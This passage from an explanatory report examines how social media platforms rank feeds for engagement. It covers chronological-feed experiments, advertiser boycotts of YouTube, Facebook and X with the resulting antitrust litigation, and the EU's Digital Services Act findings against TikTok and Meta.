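Losses from chronological feeds, by contrast, seem to persist or grow. Facebook's small loss in 2018 was still growing when the test ended, its loss over three months in 2020 was much larger, and Twitter's chronological group was still seeing far fewer posts after several years. These tests involved different feeds and different people, so they don't form a single trend. But none of them suggests that users come back once they get used to a feed without predictions. A company can profit from dropping clickbait and surplus notifications, but it has just as strong an incentive not to switch to a chronological feed.

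Leaving the decision to users changes little, because few change the settings. When Instagram let people hide like counts, only 0.72% did so, according to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case. When the company hid the counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. A platform can therefore offer a calmer version with almost no loss of engagement, provided it doesn't make that version the default.

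### Pinterest and BeReal

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of recipes, clothes and furniture, has made restraint part of its marketing. Bill Ready, its chief executive since 2022, says that other social media companies use AI to hold people's attention in ways that harm their well-being, and that Pinterest gives more weight to deliberate actions such as saving a picture. In 2023 the company launched the Inspired Internet Pledge, a commitment for technology companies to make the internet healthier, especially for young people.

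Pinterest has done well since. Its monthly users rose from 450 million at the end of 2022 to 553 million at the end of 2024, and its annual revenue grew from $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was more than 40 times Pinterest's revenue.

A save is still a form of engagement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include two Pinterest employees, note that bookmarks and other high-intent actions tend to do more to retain users than passive ones. Saves also suit Pinterest's business, because someone who saves several pictures of sofas is probably about to buy one. Pinterest found a better proxy objective for a shopping site, much as YouTube had done for video. It also expanded its shopping ads and began selling ad space through Amazon in 2023, so the change in ranking can't account for all of the growth.

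Pinterest had a reputation to repair as well as promote. In September 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. The inquest heard that Pinterest had sent her emails recommending posts about depression, and one of its executives apologized and admitted that the site had not been safe.

BeReal, a French app, went much further. Once a day, at an unpredictable time, it prompted all its users to take a photo within two minutes, using both the front and back cameras. People could see their friends' photos only after posting their own. The app had no ads, and a user could finish looking through the day's photos in a few minutes.

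BeReal became a craze among students in 2022. TikTok introduced a copy, TikTok Now, that September and closed it the following year, after the craze had passed. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that BeReal's daily users fell from about 15 million in October 2022 to fewer than 6 million in March 2023, although BeReal claimed 20 million. The French games company Voodoo bought BeReal for €500 million in June 2024, and the app began showing ads after the sale.

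Most social apps fade whether or not they try to be addictive, so BeReal's decline is weak evidence that limiting engagement fails, and its founders still sold it for half a billion euros. The decline does show how little time an app that limits engagement has to become a habit. Rivals copied BeReal's dual-camera photos, which were easy to add to an endless feed, but none copied the idea that people should be finished in five minutes.

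### How competition can make apps more addictive

*Addictive Platforms*, a 2023 paper by the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim, showed how competition between apps can harm users, even though they can leave an app that treats them badly for a better one. In the paper's model, making an app more addictive lowers the benefit people get from it but raises the benefit of each additional minute, so someone with a craving enjoys the app less overall and still wants to keep using it.

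A simple formula has both properties:

benefit from an app = √(minutes spent − d)

Here d measures how addictive the app is. The first d minutes only satisfy the craving, and enjoyment starts after that. Suppose a user has exactly 60 minutes a day for social media.

If only one app exists, it gets all 60 minutes whatever it does. It has nothing to gain from being addictive, so d stays at zero and the user's benefit is √60, or about 7.7.

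Now suppose a second, identical app arrives. The user spends 30 minutes on each and gets 2 × √30, or about 11, so competition has helped. If the first app then raises its d to 10, the user does best with equal enjoyable time on both, which means 35 minutes on the addictive app and 25 on the other. The second app has lost five minutes a day and can win them back by raising its own d to 10. The user then spends 30 minutes on each app again, but only 20 of them are enjoyable.

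Neither company has a reason to stop there. The race ends when d reaches 20 on both apps. The user then gets 10 enjoyable minutes from each, for a total benefit of 2 × √10, or about 6.3. Quitting one app and spending the whole hour on the other would give the same benefit, √40, so the user would drop either app if it became any more addictive. The user is now worse off than with a single app, and the two companies split the same hour they would have split without the race.

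The argument depends on attention being scarce. If an app can take time from sleep or homework, a company without rivals also gains from making its app addictive, and competition may then be better for users. Reels probably took some of its extra time from TikTok and some from the rest of people's day, so real users fall between these two cases. But the model does fit Meta's response to TikTok, because Meta copied it to win back time rather than offering a calmer alternative. Ichihashi and Kim also find that limiting how long people can use a platform may make it less addictive. Letting platforms charge for access may do the same, because a company that charges needs people to value the service as a whole.

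### Users who wish the app didn't exist

In the model, each user gains at least something from the apps, but *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that many people may not.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real payments depending on some of the answers. If everyone else kept using the app, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists usually treat such figures as the value of the product, and by that standard both apps benefited their users a lot.

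The researchers then asked students about deactivating the accounts of all participants at their university, including their own. On average, users would have paid $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. People without accounts would have paid more to have the others' accounts deactivated, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

The answers make sense together if being left out is worse than taking part. Setting the value of a month without the app at zero gives the following averages for its users:

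| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the university uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 | −$57 |

A TikTok user in the second row would lose another $59 by quitting alone, so each user stays, even though they would all prefer the first row. By this measure, 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the app existed.

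In the Federal Trade Commission's case, the judge inferred from steady use that customers were satisfied. The students' answers also weaken that inference, because people caught in a trap keep using the product too. The answers are weaker evidence about ranking, since students might feel just as left out of a popular app with a chronological feed, and a month off TikTok with all one's friends is more attractive than losing it for good. They do suggest that users who dislike a platform won't necessarily leave it, so a company can't count on users' dissatisfaction to hold back its rivals.

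### What a test on individuals cannot show

The trap also exposes a weakness in the feed experiments, which changed the feeds of a few people while everyone around them kept the same feed as before. Facebook's whole 2020 sample was about one in 9,000 of the 208 million American adults whose use Iyer describes. No publisher or political party would have noticed so small a change, let alone written different posts in response.

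If the change had covered everyone, publishers would have adapted, as BuzzFeed and the European parties did when Facebook began rewarding comments. Without that reward, they would have had no reason to post some of their quarrelsome material. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so users might have had to scroll through far more routine posts. The people in the experiment saw neither effect, and their feeds also contained posts that friends had found through ranked feeds and passed on.

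The loss also depends on how people respond when their friends use the platform less. Suppose ranking less aggressively for engagement makes each person use a platform 20% less, and every 1% fall in friends' activity reduces a person's own use by another 0.3%, because there are fewer new photos and replies to come back for. The total loss would be 20% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 29%. An experiment on scattered individuals would measure only the 20%. People who use the app mainly to avoid missing out could relax once their friends used it less, but the company would lose some of their use too.

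Tucker told Marketplace that the experiment might have had a different result if it had run for two years instead of three months, and that changing one platform left people with all their other sources. TikTok and YouTube could absorb the time that Instagram lost in the experiment, and neither had to respond to it. Had Meta made the change for everyone, its rivals could have advertised to the bored users or ranked their own feeds even more aggressively, and the loss might have been larger than 10%. If every platform had made the change at once, people could not have switched to a more absorbing feed, and each company's loss could have been much smaller.

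## Advertiser boycotts of YouTube, Facebook and X

Advertisers publicly withdrew from YouTube in 2017, Facebook in 2020, and Twitter (now X) starting in 2022, but only X lost a large part of its revenue. Advertisers ought to be a stronger check on platforms than users are, because they supply nearly all the money and can stop spending within hours, while users mostly keep using feeds they dislike.

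### YouTube, 2017

In February 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on videos by supporters of Islamic State and by neo-Nazis. The brands had paid to reach certain kinds of people, and Google's software placed the ads on whatever those people watched. Because YouTube shares ad revenue with uploaders, the brands were paying the extremists.

In mid-March the British government, The Guardian and the British arm of the advertising agency Havas suspended their spending. AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed within a week, and by the end of the month the press had counted about 250 companies in the boycott. Analysts at Nomura estimated that Google could lose $750 million that year.

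Nobody outside Google can check that estimate properly, because Alphabet first published YouTube's advertising revenue in 2020 and the figures go back only to 2017. That revenue rose 37%, from $8.15 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. Even if YouTube lost the full $750 million in 2017, its 2018 revenue was still 25% higher than what it would have earned in 2017 without the loss.

Within days, Google gave advertisers more ways to exclude content, made the default settings stricter and promised to hire more reviewers. In January 2018 YouTube limited ads to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Many small creators with no connection to extremism lost their ad income as a result. The rule also tied creators' pay more closely to watch time.

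In June 2017 Google made one concession that affected the recommender system. It said it would stop recommending inflammatory religious and supremacist videos that didn't clearly break its rules, a forerunner of the wider change to borderline videos in 2019. Politicians were also pressing Google after the recent terrorist attacks in London and Manchester, so the change can't be credited to advertisers alone.

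Most companies resumed advertising on YouTube within months. Procter & Gamble stayed away for over a year and returned in April 2018 on fewer than 10,000 channels, down from 3 million. In the meantime, it had cut more than $100 million of digital advertising in a single quarter and noticed no effect on sales, which was arguably worse for Google than the boycott. Smaller boycotts followed in November 2017 and February 2019 over predatory comments on videos of children. YouTube turned off comments on most such videos, and it kept growing throughout.

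### Facebook, July 2020

During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, President Trump posted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter put a warning over the post, but Facebook took no action. On 17 June 2020 a group of civil rights organizations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, launched Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July.

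More than 1,000 companies joined the July 2020 boycott of Facebook, including Verizon and Ben & Jerry's. Others, such as Coca-Cola and Starbucks, paused their social media ads without joining. But Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, and it told investors that the largest 100 had supplied 16% of its revenue that spring. The tracking firm Pathmatics had put the figure at about 6% for 2019. Even at Facebook's higher figure, losing all 100 for the whole of July would have cost it about 5% of the quarter's revenue, assuming nobody else bought the ad space.

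The actual cut was much smaller. According to The New York Times, Pathmatics estimated that the top 100 advertisers spent $221.4 million between 1 and 29 July, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. If their spending made up 16% of Facebook's revenue, a 12% cut would have reduced its July revenue by about 2%.

| Quarter of 2020 | Facebook's advertising revenue | Change from a year earlier |
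|---|---|---|
| January–March | $17.4 billion | +17% |
| April–June | $18.3 billion | +10% |
| July–September | $21.2 billion | +22% |
| October–December | $27.2 billion | +31% |

These totals don't show the boycott's effect on its own, because the pandemic first cut advertising and then sent shoppers and shops online. A more useful figure is Facebook's revenue growth in the first three weeks of July, which was about 10%, the same as in the previous quarter. Since revenue grew 22% over the whole quarter, it must have grown about 28% in August and September. If the boycott had reduced revenue by about 2%, the boycotters' return could explain only a small part of that acceleration.

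Small advertisers reduce the effect of a boycott in two ways. First, they keep spending. A shop that gets half its orders through Facebook can't afford to leave for a month, and its absence would go unnoticed. Second, they buy the space that large companies give up, because Facebook sells each ad slot by auction. In a simplified auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the top bids for a thousand views are $10, $9.50 and $9.20. If the top bidder joins a boycott, the price falls from $9.50 to $9.20, a loss of 3%. If the bids are instead $10, $6 and $3, the price falls from $6 to $3, a loss of half.

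Investors briefly expected the boycott to hurt Facebook more than it did. Facebook's shares fell 8.3% on 26 June, when Unilever said it would stop advertising there for the rest of the year, and the company lost about $56 billion in market value. The S&P 500 fell 2.4% the same day, so roughly six percentage points of the fall were specific to Facebook. The shares had recovered the whole loss by 6 July, less than a week into the boycott.

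Facebook conceded fairly little. Mark Zuckerberg announced labels for newsworthy posts that broke its rules and a ban on ads portraying ethnic groups or immigrants as a threat. In September Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with the advertising industry on common definitions of harmful content. The Information reported that Zuckerberg had told staff the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Many returned in August, and Unilever in 2021.

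In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. No boycott comparable to the one in 2020 followed, and by autumn 2025 Meta's advertising revenue was growing 26% a year.

### X since 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, after promising to ease its restrictions on content. Advertisers withdrew because they worried about what their ads would appear beside (AdNews, *Elon Musk and advertisers make up*, 2026). General Motors paused its ads the day after the sale, and two of the largest agency groups, Interpublic and Omnicom, advised clients to do the same. X later alleged that at least 18 members of an advertisers' alliance stopped advertising in November and December, and that dozens more cut back substantially.

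The advertisers had some reason to worry. In a 2025 study in *PLOS One*, Daniel Hickey and colleagues counted English-language posts containing hateful terms, using software to filter out harmless uses. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Elon Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and it remained high until at least May 2023. Advertisers were staying away throughout that period, so the boycott evidently didn't restore the old level of moderation. But the study didn't compare X with a similar platform that kept its advertisers, so it can't show whether hate speech would have risen further without the boycott.

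A second wave began in November 2023. Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the next day the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters reported that ads for Apple, IBM and others had appeared beside pro-Nazi content on X. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising within two days. X then sued Media Matters, claiming it had manipulated a feed to produce those pairings, and Musk swore at the departing advertisers on stage.

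X made some concessions to advertisers. It hired Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive, to run the company, gave brands more control over where their ads appeared, and said it would reduce the reach of hateful posts. But advertisers had left partly because of Musk himself, and the new controls could not protect them from the effects of what he posted.

Four years later, much of the money has not returned. *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (Kirkland, 2026) reports that X's advertising revenue was $343 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $367 million in the second. The second-quarter figure was 18% lower than a year earlier and 66% lower than the $1.08 billion Twitter earned in the same quarter of 2022, the last for which it published results before the sale. The $713 million drop in quarterly revenue since 2022 is several times the €120 million that the European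 Commission fined X in 2025.

Advertising on X partly recovered in 2025, adding $116 million to revenue according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), before the decline resumed. Subscription revenue from X and the chatbot Grok grew by $365 million that year, which helped to fill the gap. But fewer than 1% of X's users pay for its Premium service, according to Social Media Today.

### Why X lost so much more than Facebook

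Twitter depended heavily on the advertisers that could most easily leave. About 85% of its advertising revenue came from brand advertising, which promotes a company's image over months or years, while Facebook sold far more direct-response advertising, which aims to produce an immediate click or sale. A shoe shop that switches off direct-response ads loses orders the same day, but a car maker that pauses a brand campaign may never know whether it lost a sale. Brand advertisers also have more to fear from an offensive post next to their ads, because the ads are meant to improve their image.

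Twitter's revenue was also more concentrated. In November 2022 Media Matters reported that 50 of Twitter's top 100 advertisers had apparently stopped advertising there. It estimated that they had spent about $750 million on the site that year, equal to about 17% of Twitter's $4.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2021. Those 50 companies accounted for about as large a share of Twitter's revenue as the 100 largest advertisers did of Facebook's. Twitter also had fewer small businesses bidding for the empty slots, so it was closer to the second auction, where one departure halves the price.

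Companies that stopped advertising on Twitter (now X) lost little, because they could reach most of the same people on Instagram or YouTube. Those that pulled ads from both Facebook and Instagram lost access to a much larger audience. Unlike the X boycott, the Facebook boycott also had an end date, so companies could return in August without explaining themselves.

The boycott can't account for the whole 66%. Musk dismissed about half the staff within days of the purchase, including many who sold ads, and the advertising market was weak that winter. The latest decline may have other causes too. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns X, and its finance chief credited rebuilt advertising software for the small increase between the first two quarters of 2026, according to Kirkland. If the finance chief is right, poor software probably caused some of the earlier losses.

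The loss in value is harder to estimate because X was no longer publicly traded. By August 2024 the fund manager Fidelity valued its stake at nearly 80% less than it had paid. In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in a share swap that valued X at $33 billion after debt, compared with the $44 billion Musk had paid. However, Musk controlled both companies.

His ownership also made the boycott less of a threat. An ordinary chief executive who lost two thirds of the company's advertising would probably lose the job, but Musk could continue despite the loss. X's ads now bring in only about a sixth of the revenue of SpaceX's AI division.

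### The legal attack on boycotts

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, in 2019 to write common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organizing boycotts of platforms and news outlets it disliked. X had announced days earlier that it was rejoining the alliance. Three weeks after the committee's report, X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising.

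The federation closed GARM within days. X later added more defendants, including Nestlé, Shell, Lego and Pinterest, which competes with X for advertising but had also advertised there. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that X had warned companies it might sue them if they didn't buy ads.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit over the advertising boycott on 26 March 2026. Antitrust law protects competition, so X had to show more than lost revenue. The advertisers had decided not to buy ads on X, but they had not tried to help one of its rivals corner the market or to stop anyone else from buying, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. Boyle wrote that X's customers had "collectively chose[n] X's competitors over X", in a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended the food company Tyson. She didn't have to decide whether the advertisers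 had acted together, because X would have lost even if they had.

X appealed. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that Boyle's test is too narrow. When members of a trade association jointly bargain for better terms, he writes, they directly harm the company they are bargaining with, whether or not a competitor gains. One of his precedents is a 1990 Supreme Court case about lawyers in Washington who jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The precedent fits X's case imperfectly because those lawyers wanted a higher price, while the advertisers mostly wanted different rules on content. But the argument isn't frivolous, because an agreement among buyers on the quality they will accept can also restrict competition.

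The US Justice Department backed X's appeal against ten advertisers that August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). By then X had settled with the federation, which promised never to revive GARM or create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands are still defending the ruling, and have told the appeal court that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

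The Federal Trade Commission targeted the agencies that buy ads for these companies. Omnicom wanted to buy Interpublic for $13.5 billion, which would create the world's largest media-buying agency. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the merger on condition that Omnicom stop withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Omnicom may still do so at a client's "express and individualized direction". The final order, that September, added a compliance monitor and, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, extended the restriction to publishers' views about the truthfulness of news reporting.

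In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 on a "Brand Safety Floor", below which a website risked losing all its advertising. The three agencies agreed to similar orders, as did Havas in June. The FTC now has orders covering the six largest agency groups.

Under these orders, a company can still stop advertising wherever it likes, but it is harder for many companies to leave together. In 2022 a few agencies could recommend pausing ads to hundreds of clients at once, whereas an agency must now wait for each client's instruction before avoiding a publisher over its politics.

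The FTC also demanded documents from 17 organizations, including Media Matters and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Media Matters won a court order blocking the demand, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). NewsGuard sued in February 2026, and the agency withdrew its demand two months later, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. In October 2026, NewsGuard was still challenging the Omnicom condition on appeal, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes judges asking how the agency had harmed the company.

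The litigation has done little for X's revenue so far. If GARM had been keeping advertisers away from X, they should have returned after it closed in August 2024. Nearly two years later, X was earning less from advertisers than it had the year before. Some may have grown used to advertising elsewhere, but the simpler explanation is that many had their own reasons for leaving.

### What advertisers objected to

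All three boycotts could have happened even if the platforms had shown posts in chronological order. Google's software would still have put ads on extremist videos that people found through search. Facebook would still have had to decide whether to leave Trump's post up, and Musk would still have written his own posts. Stop Hate for Profit came closest to challenging engagement ranking, because one of its ten demands was that Facebook stop recommending groups associated with hate or conspiracy theories. Meeting that demand would still have left engagement ranking in place for everything else.

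Advertisers have little reason to object to engagement ranking in general, since it produces the attention they buy. If people spend less time on a feed, there are fewer ad slots to bid for and prices rise. But advertisers prefer their ads to appear among innocuous posts, such as recipes and holiday photos.

Boycotts can still make the most hostile engagement unprofitable, at least on a platform that depends on large brands. In the browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced the number of ads people saw on Twitter by 6%. X has since lost 66% of its advertising revenue. If looser moderation caused even a tenth of that loss, toxic posts have cost the company more than their extra engagement was worth. On Facebook, hiding toxic posts reduced the number of ads people saw by 27%, while the boycott probably cost about 2% of one month's revenue,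 so the extra engagement was worth more than the boycott cost. The experiment covered only browsing on computers, so both comparisons are rough, but the difference between the two companies is large.

Despite X's losses, SpaceX still intends to raise X's revenue "by increasing engagement", according to the filing for its stock-market listing, as quoted by Social Media Today.

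## The Digital Services Act cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has objected to how feeds rank posts, whereas advertisers objected mainly to what appeared next to their ads. In 2026 the Commission told TikTok and Meta that their recommender systems were putting users at risk and had to change. It acted under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, but has not yet fined either company under that law.

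### What the law requires of a feed

Under Article 27, a platform must explain in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and why. The explanation has to be in plain language, but it doesn't have to include numerical weights like those X published. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must also let people switch between them directly from the feed.

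Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In its July 2025 guidelines on this article, the Commission advised platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave.

The Act places heavier duties on very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to minors and to people's mental and physical well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and lists adapting their recommender systems as one option.

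Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from their personal data. This version need not be chronological. TikTok's version, introduced in August 2023, showed people videos that were popular in their area and around the world. Such a feed can still rank by engagement, using everyone's behaviour instead of the viewer's own.

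None of these articles bans engagement ranking. A company breaks Article 34 by assessing a risk badly and Article 35 by doing too little to reduce it, so the Commission has to build a separate case about each platform's design. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) argues that these duties clearly cover TikTok's design, because design choices can expose people to more harmful content and weaken their control over their own behavior.

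### From investigation to fine

The Commission usually starts by requesting information and may then open formal proceedings. If it thinks the company has broken the law, it issues a provisional view called a preliminary finding. The company can inspect the Commission's files and reply. A final decision can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026) explains.

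The company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can close the case by making them binding. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. A company that does not comply with a final decision risks further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### TikTok Lite's rewards

The fastest case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users of its rewards programme earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers and other rewards.

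On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching the programme without first assessing the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend it. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. TikTok also committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made that commitment binding.

The programme was new, ran in only two countries and was easy to remove, whereas TikTok had much more to lose from a change to the For You feed. The breach was also easy to prove, because the DSA requires companies to carry out a risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

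### Infinite scroll and minors' accounts

The European Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to a press release reprinted by IT-Online. Almost two years later, on 6 February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding on the app's design in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It argued that constantly "rewarding" people with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use.

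According to the Commission, TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders, and its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

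Only part of this case is about ranking. An app with a chronological feed can also have infinite scroll, autoplay and late-night notifications, so a company that had stopped ranking by engagement could still have faced most of the same complaints.

The July finding has even less to do with ranking. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, and it can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes that only people a minor has accepted should see the minor's videos by default, and that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to others in the For You feed. This would change whose videos appear in the feed but not how strongly TikTok optimizes it to keep people watching. TikTok's reply was much milder this time, saying that it would review the findings and work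 constructively with the regulator, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

### The "rabbit hole" finding

On 6 November 2026 the Commission directly challenged how TikTok ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. This is harmless for cooking videos, but a person who keeps watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image can end up with an endless supply of them. The algorithm treats watching or liking such videos as "positive signs of interest", in the words of the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), even when the videos may be making the viewer feel worse.

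*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes how investigators built the case. They used TikTok's files, studied about 20,000 videos and consulted experts in psychology, psychiatry and system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. An official called this the "least harmful" category. The Commission argues that hundreds of such videos in a row can do damage even if no single one does, so TikTok can't solve the problem by deleting more videos.

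TikTok had already identified some of this risk in its 2025 risk assessment, where it calls the risk "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. But Isola (2026) shows in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the assessment does little to measure this risk. TikTok rates it only as part of a category called "online engagement risks", which also covers extended use and people comparing themselves with others. It rates the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

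TikTok partly bases the lower rating on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, called dispersion, spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules. So, as Isola points out, you can't tell from the number of removals whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows.

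The Commission concluded that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops having an effect after a while. It wants TikTok to give more weight to people's explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time when recommending videos, and make controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

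Removing viewing time would change the ranking a great deal. In the earlier example based on TikTok's leaked formula, a cooking video that people watched for 20 seconds scored 3.15 points, and a joke they watched for six seconds scored 2.65. Without the points for viewing time, the joke would win by 2.05 to 1.15. TikTok would also lose much of the advantage of showing one video at a time, because it learns so much from how long people watch each one.

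However, rabbit holes could persist even if TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos. The Commission says that likes also contribute to the problem, and a teenager who likes every sad video would still prompt the system to find more of them. Dropping viewing time would mainly help people who linger on distressing videos without meaning to ask for more. To help the others, TikTok would have to give much more weight to what people say they want when asked directly, or improve dispersion.

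A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. Officials also said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system and, as far as they knew, the first such action anywhere. That slightly overstates how new the November case was, because the Commission had already asked TikTok to adapt its recommender system in the February finding. But a penalty in the November case would clearly be for the optimization itself, since a chronological feed would not respond to someone's interest in sad videos by finding hundreds more from strangers.

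TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works and its commitment to safety. It has not yet given the Commission its full reply.

### The cases against Meta and X

The Commission opened a similar investigation of Facebook and Instagram on 16 May 2024. Its preliminary finding of 10 July 2026 closely follows its February finding against TikTok's addictive design. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta overlooked evidence about minors' use at night and about how optimizing Reels and Stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, and a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented". The Commission was still investigating whether Meta's recommender systems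 create rabbit holes.

Meta has also faced DSA cases that have little to do with ranking. In April 2026 the Commission provisionally found that the company was failing to keep children under 13 off its apps. In November it closed another dispute by accepting Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 3 December it added a provisional finding about scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

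X has engaged with the DSA more than most companies, mainly by fighting it, and was the first to be fined under it. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of transparency rules. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists among them a misleading blue checkmark that anyone could buy and an inadequate public archive of ads. The third was restricting researchers' access to data. None of the three depended on how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the risks of its recommender system, including those of a planned switch to one based on Grok.

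| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary finding | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | April 2024 | None | Programme withdrawn, August 2024 |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | No final decision |
| TikTok, minors' accounts | February 2024 | July 2026 | No final decision |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | February 2024 | November 2026 | No final decision |
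| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | No final decision |
| X, transparency | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |

### A Dutch court and the feed without profiling

A Dutch court acted on Meta's feeds before the Commission did. Meta had introduced feeds without profiling in August 2023, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained that they were hard to find and that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court agreed and gave Meta two weeks to make the feeds without profiling easy to reach and to keep people's choice when they closed the app. The group had wanted a ruling before the Dutch general election on 29 October.

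The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million, an amount Meta was then earning about every 15 minutes. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the Commission, not national courts, should decide such questions.

The ruling applied only to Dutch users, and anyone who didn't opt out kept the profiled feed. Its commercial effect depends on how many people would switch, which the DSA doesn't require platforms to publish. Evidence from other settings suggests that the number depends heavily on how visible the choice is. X offers its chronological feed in a tab beside the algorithmic one, and 24% of the users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had chosen it. By contrast, fewer than 1% of Instagram's users chose to hide like counts.

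X's users may have unusual tastes, and hiding like counts is a much smaller change than giving up a personalised feed. Still, the difference may explain why Meta would resist an order that only makes an existing option easier to find. If 1% of people use a calmer feed and each spends 20% less time on the app, total time falls by 0.2%. If 24% use it, total time falls by nearly 5%, about as much as the drop Zuckerberg announced in January 2018.

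### How much the law deters

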